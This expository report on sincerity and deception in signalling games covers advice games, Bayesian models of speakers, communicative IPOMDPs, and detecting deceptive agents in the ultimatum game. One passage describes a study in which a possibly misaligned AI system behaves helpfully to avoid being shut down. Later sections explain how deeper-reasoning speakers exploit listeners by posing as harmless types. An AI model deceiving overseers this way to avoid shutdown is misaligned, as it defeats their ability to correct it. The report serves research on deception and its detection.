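# Sincerity and truthful signalling between agents: when speakers gain from reporting their beliefs accurately

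## Sincere reports, accurate reports and a simple game of advice

A speaker is sincere when the literal content of its message matches what it believes. A house seller who believes the roof leaks but calls it sound is insincere. Philosophers of language, economists and, more recently, computer scientists study sincerity because speakers often know things that listeners need to know, and often have a reason to distort them. The main problem is to explain when a speaker that cares about its own payoff does best by reporting what it believes, and how a listener can tell whether this is true of a given speaker.

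### Sincerity, accuracy and informativeness

Sincerity is easy to confuse with accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy is how well the speaker's belief matches the world. Informativeness is how much a listener can learn from a message if they know the speaker's strategy, which is the rule the speaker uses to choose a message in each situation.

A sincere report can be inaccurate if the speaker is mistaken. In an example from *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes this, but it is false. George is already being honest, so he would need better evidence to give Hillary an accurate report.

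The opposite case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Fascist guards question a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta's statement was true but insincere. A listener who judged him only by whether his statements were true would count this one in his favour, so there is reason to be careful with track records as evidence of sincerity.

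An exaggerated report can be insincere but still informative. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) uses the word "puffery" for inflated claims that everybody expects and discounts, such as a seller's praise of a product or an overblown letter of recommendation. Suppose a referee adds two points to every mark he gives, so that a student he rates at 6 gets an 8. Every mark misstates his opinion, but a reader who knows the habit can recover it exactly by subtracting two. (If the scale stops at 10, students he rates at 8, 9 and 10 all get a 10, and the reader can no longer tell them apart.) Sincere reports can also be uninformative. If a critic truly loves every film, the reviews are all sincere but useless for choosing a film.

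### Lying, misleading and keeping silent

From here on, lying means making a statement one believes to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires more than that. The traditional definition adds that the liar must intend the other person to believe the statement. One proposed counterexample is a student who knows the dean knows he cheated, but denies it because the dean punishes only students who confess. He does not expect the dean to believe him, but some philosophers still count his denial as a lie. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that all the reasonable definitions agree at least that a liar makes an insincere statement.

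Sobel's definition of lying leaves out intention. It compares the accepted meaning of the words with what the speaker believes, and requires no theory of how the listener will react. In support, he cites an experiment by the linguists Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: whether the statement is false, whether the speaker believes it is false, and whether the speaker means to deceive. All three features affected people's verdicts, but the four stories most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

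Sobel defines deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs. A message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener closer to the truth. Formally, the deceptive message produces a belief that is a mixture of the belief the better message would have produced and some belief that assigns the truth zero probability. A speaker therefore cannot deceive a listener who ignores him, even by lying, and exaggeration that the listener discounts does not deceive either.

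People can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a misleading truth like this a palter. Mary says what she believes, so she passes the test of sincerity, but that test is weak when speakers can choose which truths to mention.

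Silence makes no statement, so on the traditional view it cannot be a lie, though it can leave a false belief uncorrected. An exception is silence that has an agreed meaning. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror did not raise his hand in answer to questions, and the court took this as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described an open kind of silence, in which the speaker opts out by saying something like "my lips are sealed", so the listener at least knows that he is holding something back.

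"This phone works" reports a belief about something already settled, while "I will take it back if it breaks" states an intention. The second is sincere if the speaker means it now, but whether it comes true depends on a choice he has yet to make, under whatever incentives he faces then. A broken promise therefore does not prove that the promise was insincere, and a listener who wants to rely on a promise has to think about the speaker's later payoffs as well as his present ones.

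### The assumption of sincerity

Most accounts of conversation start by assuming that speakers are sincere. Under Grice's maxim of quality, speakers should try to make their contributions true, and in particular should not say anything they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. David Lewis made the same assumption in his account of what it is for a population to have a language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the members follow a convention of truthfulness and trust by uttering only sentences they believe to be true and believing the sentences they hear.

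According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Lewis thought such a convention lasts because of "a common interest in communication". Grice hoped to show that anyone who cares about the purposes of conversation has reason to follow the maxims, but he admitted that he did not know whether the argument could work. Neither account helps much when an adviser earns money from the listener's false beliefs.

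### The advice game

A simple game illustrates the difficulty precisely. A product's quality, the *state*, is either Good or Bad with equal chance. The speaker, an adviser, sees the state and sends a *message*, "good" or "bad". The listener, who cannot inspect the product, hears the message and chooses an *action*, to buy or not to buy. Because the adviser always knows the state, any false message he sends is insincere.

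*Payoffs* are numbers that measure how well an outcome suits each player. The listener gets +1 if she buys a Good product, −2 if she buys a Bad one and 0 if she does not buy. Her *prior*, the probability she gives Good before hearing any advice, is one half. Her expected payoff from buying is then ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, so without advice she does not buy. If her probability of Good is p, her expected payoff from buying is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above two thirds, so an adviser who wants a sale has to raise p above that level.

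How much a message changes her belief depends on how the adviser uses it. By *Bayes' rule*, the probability that the product is Good after a given message is the share of Good products among all the cases in which she would hear that message. Suppose the adviser calls every Good product "good" and also one in four Bad products. Of eight typical products, four are Good and four are Bad, so he calls five "good", and four of those five are Good. On hearing "good", she should put the probability that the product is Good at 4/5, so buying is worth 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4. In general, if he calls every Good product and a share q of the Bad products "good", her probability after that message is 1/(1 + q).

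The adviser's payoff has two parts. He gets a share *a* of the listener's gain or loss, which represents how much he cares about her interests. He also gets a commission *c* if she buys, whatever the quality. Both *a* and *c* are at least zero. We assume for now that she believes what he says.

| State | Message | Listener's action | Her payoff | Adviser's payoff | With a = 0.5, c = 0.6 | With a = 0.5, c = 1.5 |
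|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "good" | buys | +1 | a + c | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Good | "bad" | does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | "good" | buys | −2 | c − 2a | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bad | "bad" | does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the product is Good, the adviser has no reason to say otherwise. The Bad state is where he may want to lie. Honesty brings him 0 there and a lie brings him c − 2a, so honesty pays exactly when

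c ≤ 2a.

The 2 is the listener's loss from a Bad purchase, and the speaker bears a share a of that loss. If her loss were larger, the commission could also be larger without doing harm.

When a = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the lie would leave the adviser 0.4 worse off on balance. He therefore reports honestly in both states, and the listener is right to believe him. Their strategies form an *equilibrium* because neither side gains by changing strategy alone and her beliefs follow Bayes' rule. On average, she earns 0.5 per product and he earns 0.55.

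If the commission rises to 1.5, a lie about a Bad product brings him 0.5 when she believes him, so he will say "good" every time. That makes q equal to 1, and her probability after hearing "good" is 1/2, the same as before he spoke. Buying is again worth −½, so she does not buy.

As long as "good" makes a sale more likely, he gains by saying it about every Bad product. She would still be willing to buy if he lied about no more than half of them, since her probability that the product is Good would stay at or above two thirds, but he has no reason to stop at half. So there is no equilibrium in which she buys. That leaves only a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

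Both lose, since honest advice would earn her 0.5 on average and him 1.0, and now each earns nothing. He would gladly promise beforehand to be honest, but that promise only states his intent, and if she relied on it, he would gain by breaking it the first time he saw a Bad product. He keeps calling Bad products "good", which is lying without deception under Sobel's definitions.

Whether universal lying succeeds depends on what the listener would do if she knew nothing. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, describe a game where it succeeds. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned with its human overseer's preferences. It gains far more from staying switched on than from following its own inclinations, so it acts helpfully in both cases. The overseer gains 1 from a right decision about shutdown and loses 1 from a wrong one.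 At even odds, leaving the system on is therefore as good as any other choice, and in the equilibrium they examine the overseer always leaves it on. In the advice game, the listener loses twice as much from a bad purchase as she gains from a good one, so she does not buy.

Their paper also defines the incentive to deceive in a way that avoids the disputed question of whether artificial agents have beliefs or intentions. Roughly, the incentive exists when the speaker has reason to influence the listener's choice, that reason would disappear if the listener could observe the fact directly, and the listener chooses differently than she would if she observed it.

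A low commission makes honest advice possible but does not guarantee it. Sobel points out that babbling is an equilibrium in every game of *cheap talk*, where messages cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified. The adviser may as well say anything if the listener ignores him, and she is right to ignore him if his messages don't depend on the truth. There is also an equilibrium in which "bad" means Good and "good" means Bad, so the same purchases take place as under honest advice but every message is a lie. To rule this out, the players must not only share a language and predict each other correctly but also use the words in their accepted sense, which Lewis's convention supplies.

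All of this supposes that the listener knows a and c. In practice she often has to guess at the commission.

### Ways to restore honesty

With a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, the adviser's commission is 0.5 too high for truthful reporting to be in his interest. The simplest of several remedies is to align his interests with hers, by cutting the commission to 1 or raising his share of her payoff to 0.75. In games with more possible states, a speaker whose interests only partly match the listener's can still convey rough information. In a partition equilibrium, for example, the speaker reveals only the interval that contains the state.

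A penalty for lying changes the same calculation. A fine of 0.5 for calling a Bad product "good" removes the seller's gain from lying, and so would an equally strong dislike of lying. A warranty can have a similar effect by acting as a costly signal, because it costs the seller of a Bad product more than the seller of a Good one.

Evidence can take the place of trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper on the theory of such games, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*

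 traces one family of models to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. If only a Good product can pass a certain test, an adviser with a Good product will show her the result and collect his 2.0, and she can treat a missing result as bad news.

Repeated dealings give the adviser something to lose. One successful lie gains him 0.5, while an honest relationship is worth an average of 1.0 per product to him. If she stops listening once she catches him lying, and he cares enough about future business, he will not lie.

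The last way is to pay the adviser for accuracy. The listener asks him for the probability that the product is Good and pays him by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives him the highest expected payment when he states the probability he believes. The payment has to be large enough to outweigh what he gains from a sale. Someone also has to find out eventually how the product performed. If nobody does, the payment has to depend on something else, such as how his report relates to those of other advisers.

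## How a listener infers sincerity from a model of the speaker

In the advice game, a listener can work out how far to believe the adviser without knowing whether his commission is low enough to keep him honest. She needs a probability that he is honest and an account of what an honest adviser and a dishonest one would each say about each product.

### An adviser with an unknown commission

Let λ be the probability that the adviser is honest. An honest adviser says "good" only about Good products, and a dishonest one says it about everything. A Good product therefore always gets a "good", while a Bad one gets it with probability 1 − λ. That probability takes the place of q, the share of Bad products called "good", in the earlier formula 1/(1 + q), so

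P(Good | "good") = 1/(2 − λ).

When λ is 0.8, hearing "good" raises her probability that the item is good to 0.83, and buying is worth 0.5 to her. When λ is 0.5, that probability is two thirds and buying is worth nothing, so she buys only if λ exceeds 0.5. Then the dishonest adviser also makes the sale, because she cannot tell his "good" from an honest one.

If she buys and the product turns out to be Good, she has no reason to trust the adviser more than she did before the advice, since both kinds of adviser call a Good product "good". With λ at 0.8, her trust drops to 0.67 when she hears "good", because a dishonest adviser says it twice as often as an honest one. It returns to 0.8 when the product proves Good, and would still be 0.8 after ten successes in a row. If the product proves Bad, her trust falls to zero.

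A report of "bad" is different. Only an honest adviser would send it, since it costs him the commission, so it raises λ to 1 at once, even if she never sees the product. When she looks back over an adviser's record, she should therefore give most weight to the reports that went against his interest. (A dishonest adviser who looks further ahead might call a Bad product "bad" to earn trust for a later lie, and "bad" would then no longer be proof.)

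### The general rule

Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, gives a version of this reasoning that covers any speaker. The listener holds a *speaker model*, θ, which describes the speaker's beliefs, payoffs, sensors and way of choosing. Let s be the state of the world, o what the speaker observes, m his message, and θ′ the speaker model after the observation has changed his beliefs. Then

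p(s, θ′ | m) ∝ p(m | θ′) × p(θ′ | o, θ) × p(o | s, θ) × p(s, θ).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener calculates the right-hand side for every combination of state and speaker that she considers possible, then scales the results so they add up to 1. She does not see what the speaker observed, so she adds the results for everything he might have observed.

The factors follow the order of events if one reads them from right to left:

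- p(s, θ) is the listener's prior, which now covers the state and the speaker jointly.
- p(o | s, θ) describes the speaker's sensor, or how likely he is to observe o when the state is s.
- p(θ′ | o, θ) describes the speaker's own updating, or what he comes to believe after observing o.
- p(m | θ′) is the *sincerity term*, the probability that a speaker with those beliefs and payoffs sends message m.

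Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the problem with a friend, Joe, who checks the weather in Palo Alto and says that it is 45°F outside. The listener expected about 60, so her prior counts against the report. Joe's weather app may be set to Chicago, which would be a fault in his sensor. The updating factor covers the case where he noticed the setting and allowed for it, so that his belief differs from the number on the screen. The sincerity term matters because he may also be a prankster. If he puts on shorts as he speaks, that is evidence against his report. The full version of the rule accounts for such evidence by using the joint probability of the speaker's message and his physical action.

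In the advice game the adviser always knows the state, so the two middle factors drop out. Suppose instead that his inspections are right nine times in ten, with λ still at 0.8. Her probability after "good" falls from 0.83 to 0.77. It would also be 0.77 if the adviser were certain to be honest but his inspections were right only 77% of the time, so she cannot tell from a single "good" whether poor inspections or a bad motive are to blame. After "bad", her probabilities would differ. Only an honest adviser gives that report, so she should believe it with probability 0.90 in the first case and 0.77 in the second.

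### Where the sincerity term comes from

Gmytrasiewicz, who calls sincerity the most challenging part of the update, assumes that agents are sincere "to the extent that it pays off for them" and derives the sincerity term from the speaker's payoffs. Under Grice's maxim of quality, the listener would take the speaker's sincerity for granted.

The listener first works out U(m), the payoff that a speaker described by θ can expect from sending each message. She then turns these payoffs into probabilities with the *softmax* rule:

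p(m | θ) = exp[β U(m)] / Σ exp[β U(m′)],

where the sum runs over all the messages m′ he could send. The number β measures how reliably he picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always choosing the message that pays most. In the full version the speaker chooses a message and a physical action together, so the rule applies to pairs.

The idea comes from *rational speech act* models, which Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and others developed to explain how people interpret language. In these models, the listener asks which beliefs would have made an utterance the speaker's best choice. Gmytrasiewicz keeps this method of inference but allows the speaker to have any payoff, including a gain from the listener's mistakes.

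We can apply the rule to the payoffs in the advice game. In this example, β = 5, the adviser's share of the listener's gains and losses is a = 0.5, and he expects her to believe him.

| | Commission 0.6 | Commission 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| His gain from calling a Bad product "good" | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability that he calls a Good product "good" | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Probability that he calls a Bad product "good" | 0.12 | 0.92 |
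| Her probability of Good after hearing "good" | 0.89 | 0.52 |

She should buy if the first adviser recommends the product, and ignore the second adviser's recommendation. Under the earlier condition for honesty, c ≤ 2a, advisers switched from honesty to lying once the commission exceeded 1. Under softmax, the probability that an adviser lies about a Bad product rises gradually with the commission, and is one half when the commission is exactly 1.

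The table assumes that the adviser expects the listener to believe him. He gains less from lying if he expects her to doubt him, and nothing if he expects her to ignore him. So to work out his payoffs, she needs to judge what he thinks she will do with the message.

### Agents that model each other and plan what to say

Gmytrasiewicz builds these layers of belief into a planning framework called the *communicative interactive POMDP*, or CIPOMDP. *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* (Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari, 2019) presented a short version the year before.

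A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, describes a single agent that must act without seeing the state of the world directly. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, how actions change the state, what the agent may observe afterwards and what rewards it receives. The agent plans using a belief, a probability for each state, which it updates after every observation.

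An *interactive* POMDP adds a second agent. The first agent now has beliefs about pairs of a physical state and a model of the other agent. That model contains the other agent's beliefs and its *frame*, Gmytrasiewicz's term for everything else about the agent, such as its payoffs, sensors and possible actions.

The other agent's beliefs may include a model of the first agent, so the models are nested. An agent at *nesting level* 0 has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent models others as level 0, and a level-2 agent can model them as level 1 or level 0. No agent can model another as reasoning more deeply than itself. Because the nesting is finite, an agent can compute a prediction of what the others will do.

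Gmytrasiewicz illustrates how much such models can reveal with a well-known puzzle. Cheryl tells Albert and Bernard that her birthday is May 15, 16 or 19, June 17 or 18, July 14 or 16, or August 14, 15 or 17. She then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he does not know the date but knows that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard would know it only if the day were the 18th or 19th, which each appear once in the list, so the month cannot be May or June. Bernard replies that he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th because it occurs in both remaining months. Albert then says he knows it too. August still has two possible dates, so the birthday must be July 16.

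The audience works out the date, which neither man mentions, from what each must know to say what he says. This depends on both men being sincere. If Albert might be lying, his first remark makes May and June less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The *communicative* part of the framework adds messages. In each round, an agent chooses a physical action and a message together, then makes an observation, receives the other agent's message and updates its beliefs. A message is an action for the speaker and an observation for the listener. Unlike opening a door, sending a message changes nothing in the physical world, so it can only have an effect by changing the listener's beliefs.

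Agents communicate by stating probabilities, such as "the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.6". These can be about the world, the other agent's beliefs or what either agent is likely to do next. An agent may also stay silent, which can be informative. The framework does not require the stated probability to match the speaker's belief.

To choose what to say, an agent looks ahead. The value of its present belief b is the most it can expect to earn from that point on:

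U(b) = max over (m, a) of [ R(b, m, a) + γ × expected U(next belief) ].

R is the immediate reward from sending message m and taking action a (a different a from the adviser's share), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 on later rewards. The next belief depends on what the agent observes and on the other agent's reply. A message that doesn't change the immediate reward can still be valuable if it leads to beliefs that allow better actions.

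A speaker's sincerity also depends on how far ahead he plans. Joe may find it funny to send the listener out in a warm coat on a 60-degree morning. He lies if he considers only that morning, but he may tell the truth if he also considers the later days when she will get back at him or refuse to believe him. To estimate his sincerity, the listener therefore has to judge both what he enjoys and how far ahead he plans.

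### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz tests the update on a standard puzzle in planning research. A hungry tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other, with equal chance of either arrangement. In each round a player can open a door or listen. A player who listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 60% of the time and from the other side 40%.

Two players face the doors together. If both open the door with the gold, each gets 20. If both open the tiger's door, each loses 50, and if they open different doors, each loses 100. Listening slightly reduces the payoff. Both players know that they share these payoffs, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Both send and receive messages, but it is simplest to treat one as the listener and the other as the speaker.

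With no messages, her belief depends only on the growls she hears. A growl from the left is 1.5 times as likely when the tiger is on the left as when it is on the right (0.6 against 0.4), so each one multiplies the odds on "left" by 1.5. After n left growls and no right ones, the probability of "left" is 1.5ⁿ/(1.5ⁿ + 1). She starts at 0.5 at step 1 and hears one growl per step after that, so seven left growls bring her to 0.94 at step 8.

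In Gmytrasiewicz's example the players also tell each other their true beliefs, and every growl comes from the left. Her belief then rises much faster:

| Step | Growls she has heard | Message she receives | Speaker's growls behind it | Total growls | Her probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | "0.6" | 1 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3 | "0.77" | 2 | 5 | 0.88 |
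| 5 | 4 | "0.88" | 3 | 7 | 0.94 |

At step 5 she opens the right-hand door. Her belief of 0.94 rests on seven growls, three of which her partner heard and reported to her. If she were alone, she would have the same belief, also based on seven growls, at step 8.

At step 3, the listener's own two growls put her belief at 0.69. The speaker then reports a probability of 0.6, and her belief rises to 0.77 even though his report is lower than her own estimate. She infers what a sincere speaker with his hearing must have heard to believe 0.6 at that point, which is one growl from the left. She therefore updates exactly as if she had heard one more growl from the left herself, instead of moving her belief towards 0.6.

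The speaker's 0.77 at step 4 rests on three growls, but he heard only two of them himself. The listener told him about the third earlier. If she treated his message as three new growls, she would double-count her own growl and the one behind his first message, and would reach 0.94 when the evidence supports only 0.88. The Bayesian update avoids this without any special correction because her model of the speaker includes how he came to his belief.

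This overconfidence could lead her to open a door when the expected payoff is negative. Suppose she opens the right-hand door while her partner is still listening. In the example, she gets 9 if the tiger is on the left and loses 101 if it is on the right. If the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.94, her expected payoff is 0.94 × 9 − 0.06 × 101, or about 2.4, but at 0.88 it is about −4.2.

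The comparison of five steps with eight describes a lucky run. Even when the tiger is on the left, all seven growls come from that side less than 3% of the time. In most games, some growls conflict, and a lone player and a pair both take longer to become confident. The pair still collects evidence almost twice as fast as a lone player, as long as the messages are sincere.

### When the speaker may be a foe

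Gmytrasiewicz only sketches what happens when the listener suspects that her partner has different payoffs. She would then have to consider that a partner who reports "left" may have heard a growl on the right and want her to open the tiger's door. He leaves the calculation for later work, but Bayes' rule is enough to solve a small case. The figures that follow were calculated for this report, using his growl accuracy of 60%.

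Each player has heard one growl. With probability λ the speaker is a friend, who reports the side he heard, and otherwise he is a foe, who reports the opposite side. The listener heard hers on the left, so she gives "left" a probability of 0.60. The speaker says "left".

| Probability that he is a friend (λ) | Her belief in "left" after his report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
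| 0 | 0.50 |

A small doubt about whether the speaker is a friend does the listener little harm. If he is equally likely to be a friend or a foe, his report is worthless, because "left" is as likely to mean that he heard the tiger on the right as on the left. If she is certain that he is a foe, his insincere report is as informative as a friend's sincere one. She can infer that he heard a growl on the right, which exactly cancels the evidence from the growl she heard on the left.

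His report is also weak evidence about whether he is a friend. A friend's report matches what she heard 52% of the time (both hear correctly with probability 0.36 and both mishear with probability 0.16), and a foe's matches 48% of the time. If λ, her probability that he is a friend, starts at 0.50, a single match raises it only to 0.52.

Suppose they play many rounds, with the tiger placed afresh each time, and she compares one growl with one report in each round. To raise λ from 0.50 to 0.90, she needs about 28 more agreements than disagreements. A sincere speaker's report matches the growl in only 52 rounds out of 100, which gives four more agreements than disagreements, so she would need about 700 rounds with a sincere speaker to reach 0.90.

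Better hearing makes an enormous difference. If her growls are correct with probability q and the speaker's with probability r, one agreement moves λ from one half to

½ + ½(2q − 1)(2r − 1).

If both hear with 90% accuracy, one agreement raises λ to 0.82 and two raise it to 0.95. If her own hearing is no better than chance, q is ½ and she learns nothing about him, however good his hearing is. So when a friend and a foe use the same words equally often, her own checks limit how fast she can learn whether the speaker is sincere. His accuracy also limits how much she can learn. Even if she could see the tiger herself, a correct report from a 60%-accurate speaker would raise λ only to 0.60, because sincere speakers with poor hearing are often wrong.

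The listener learned much faster in the advice game, where a single report of "bad" proved the adviser honest without any check. A dishonest adviser always wants a sale, so he never says "bad". The foe in the tiger game wants her to open whichever door hides the tiger, so he says "left" and "right" as often as a friend does, and she cannot tell him from a friend by his words alone.

This foe is also rather simple. Reversing every report makes sense only if he thinks she takes messages at face value. Once he thinks she suspects him, he may prefer to mix true reports with false ones. In *Designing good deception*, Oey, Schachner and Vul argue that human liars do adjust in this way. In their model, liars and lie detectors treat each other as rational, and a liar must weigh what he gains from a lie against how plausible it sounds. Gmytrasiewicz suggests that a listener can protect herself by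 reasoning more deeply than the speaker or planning further ahead, but the speaker can do the same, and Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study listeners whom deeper reasoners can manipulate.

### The literal listener

The layers of modelling have to end with an agent that has no model of any other agent and so cannot reason about why anyone sent a message. Gmytrasiewicz calls this agent a *literal listener* and describes the messages it receives as coming from "no one in particular".

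He proposes that this listener takes a weighted average of its belief and the message:

new belief = (1 − δ) × old belief + δ × message,

where δ is the weight it gives to messages. If relying on messages has brought it good rewards in the past, δ should go up. In the tiger example he sets δ to 1 for simplicity, so the listener at the bottom adopts whatever it hears. He proposes a similar rule for a literal speaker, which broadcasts its true belief some of the time and otherwise stays silent, and broadcasts more often if this has paid. That rule cannot produce lies. To cover them, he says, it would need more parameters, and he gives the example of drongos, birds that scare other animals away from food with false alarm calls.

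Averaging is a poor way to combine evidence. At step 3 of the tiger game, a literal listener with a belief of 0.69 that hears "0.6" would lower its belief, although the message reports a growl on the same side. Averaging two opinions can never produce a more confident belief than the more confident of the two, even when they rest on separate evidence.

The literal listener's rule for responding to messages still matters because every speaker higher in the hierarchy eventually depends on it. A level-1 speaker plans its messages for a literal listener. If that listener ignored messages, the speaker would have no reason to choose one over another, and a level-2 listener who modelled this speaker would have no reason to attend to what the speaker says. Whether anyone in the hierarchy can gain by lying also depends on how the literal listener responds to a lie.

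Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, replace the average with a rule for learning from experience. Their listener still knows nothing about the speaker's motives. It treats messages as produced by the environment, like growls, and learns how often each message occurs in each state.

Their worked example has two states, + and −. The listener's own sensor is 85% accurate. Messages match the state with an unknown probability φ, which may be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the listener starts by giving each value a probability of one third. It then observes + and also receives the message "+". The three possible values of φ now have these probabilities:

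| Reliability of messages (φ) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always wrong) | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 (always right) | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Because the message agreed with its own observation, the listener now thinks the messages are more likely to be reliable. Its belief in + is 0.85, the same as the observation alone would have given. As in the tiger game at even odds, the first message changes the listener's opinion of the source but not of the world. With this greater trust in the source, the listener's belief in + would reach 0.94 if the state were drawn afresh and it again observed + and received "+".

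With more kinds of message, the listener keeps a count for each message in each state and estimates the probability of message m in state s as

(times m has occurred in s + 1) / (all messages received in s + number of possible messages).

If there are four possible messages, the listener's estimated probability for each starts at 1/4. If the speaker then sends eight messages in a state and six are the same, the estimate for that message in that state becomes 7/12. The listener never sees the state, so it does not know which count to increase. It has to track many possible histories and weight them by how well they fit its observations. The number of histories grows very quickly, so Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz also give an approximate method that tracks only a sample of them.

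They tested the listener in the tiger game. When message frequencies were chosen at random, the listener's estimates of them came close to the true values within 30 steps. In another test, it received the same message at every step, and its uncertainty about the tiger fell faster than that of an agent without messages. This second result is limited evidence, since an agent can become more certain without becoming more accurate. They also warn of a "bait and switch", in which a more sophisticated speaker sends reliable messages until the listener depends on them and then lies. The listener's counts cover only the speaker's past messages and don't include what he stands to gain from the next one.

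### Deception and the cost of computing

Gmytrasiewicz's 2020 paper left deception to later work, including the question of whether one could build what he calls a Bayesian lie detector. Two follow-ups appeared in 2021. One proposed a point-based method for finding approximate solutions. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz later described it as demonstrating cooperative and deceptive cases with a gullible listener and fixed message probabilities. Because such a listener cannot become suspicious, these cases can show when lying to a trusting listener benefits the speaker, but not how that listener might learn to doubt the speaker. The other follow-up was a workshop paper on sincerity and deception, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2021), in *Telling Friend from Foe*.

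Computation is a serious obstacle to going further. An agent that considers M models of its partner at each of l levels has to solve on the order of Mˡ planning problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Gmytrasiewicz notes that solving even one of these problems exactly is PSPACE-hard when the agents plan for a fixed number of rounds, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. With no limit on the number of rounds, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

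To simplify, he also assumes that messages always arrive intact, and he leaves open the exact language of messages, along with questions and commands. More important for sincerity, he assumes that each agent's frame, which includes its payoffs, stays constant. A listener can therefore learn what kind of adviser she has had all along, but the update doesn't account for an honest adviser whose commission goes up after she has learned to trust him.

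## Where the listener's inference fails

A listener who updates by Bayes' rule can only divide her belief among the types of speaker she has considered. If the actual speaker fits none of them, more evidence may make her more confident in a wrong answer. Such gaps are inevitable when speakers and listeners reason about each other's reasoning, because every listener's models stop at some depth.

### Speakers too deep to model

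A speaker one level above the listener plans by simulating what she will believe after each thing he might do, and how she will then act. To model him correctly, she would need a model that contains this simulation, which is a copy of her own reasoning, and the copy would need a model of him in turn. The nesting levels exist to stop this regress, so she has no model of him. In effect, she assigns him a prior probability of zero, and nothing he does can raise it. He can still predict her beliefs and choose actions that fit one of the harmless speakers she does model.

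In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated such a speaker in the *iterated ultimatum game*. In each of 12 rounds, he receives one unit of money and offers the listener a share, in steps of a tenth. If she accepts, they split the money as he proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. The players don't talk, so his offers serve as messages.

The listener is at level 0, meaning that she models speakers who merely react (Alon and colleagues call these level −1). She knows three types of speaker. A random speaker makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often. The other two are threshold speakers, who keep as much as they can, and one insists on at least 0.1 of the unit and the other on at least 0.5. Threshold speakers open with offers near zero and raise them after a rejection, so she does best to keep rejecting until they will go no higher. A random speaker's next offer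 doesn't depend on her answer, so she gains nothing by rejecting and accepts every offer.

A level-1 speaker exploits the listener's inference about what type of speaker he is. He opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold speaker would hardly ever make, so she concludes that he makes offers at random. He then cuts his offers sharply, and she accepts them because she thinks refusing would not affect his later offers.

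In the simulations, for all 12 rounds, the listener kept believing that the speaker was random. She earned about 0.1 per round, while a random speaker would have given her 0.5 on average. The deceptive speaker kept 40% more than she expected if his minimum share was 0.1, and 70% more if it was 0.5.

A random speaker's offers would average 0.1 or less over 12 rounds in fewer than one in a million games. The listener misses this because Bayes' rule only compares her models with one another, so she can't use it to detect that even the best of them fits badly.

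### Noticing that no model fits

Alon and colleagues let the listener ask that further question. Their ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) keeps the Bayesian update and adds two checks. The listener applies both to each of her models after every round.

One check tests the speaker's behaviour. The listener simulates 200 sequences of offers from the model and compresses each with gzip, a common file-compression program. A sequence that repeats the same low offer shrinks more than a varied one. The speaker's actual sequence passes if its compression falls between two percentiles of the simulated values, set by δ. With δ = 0.1, these are the 10th and 90th percentiles. The other check applies the same test to the listener's total earnings, with ω in place of δ.

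The listener permanently discards any model of the speaker that fails either check. When none is left, she concludes that her models don't include the speaker she is facing, and she stops basing her actions on her beliefs about him. In the ultimatum game, she then rejects every further offer, a policy known as *grim trigger*. This costs her money too, but a speaker who can simulate her will predict the rejections and has reason to avoid provoking them, so she can deter a trick that she doesn't understand.

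The level-1 speaker still poses as random, but he now has to vary his offers and pay out more. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of his earnings to hers fell by more than 40%. Her own average payoff per round depended heavily on the settings:

| Speaker | Listener without the checks | Listener with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at loose settings, less at strict ones |
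| Deceiver who keeps at least 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 at the best settings, below 0.05 at the worst |
| Deceiver who keeps at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when δ and ω are both 0.1 |

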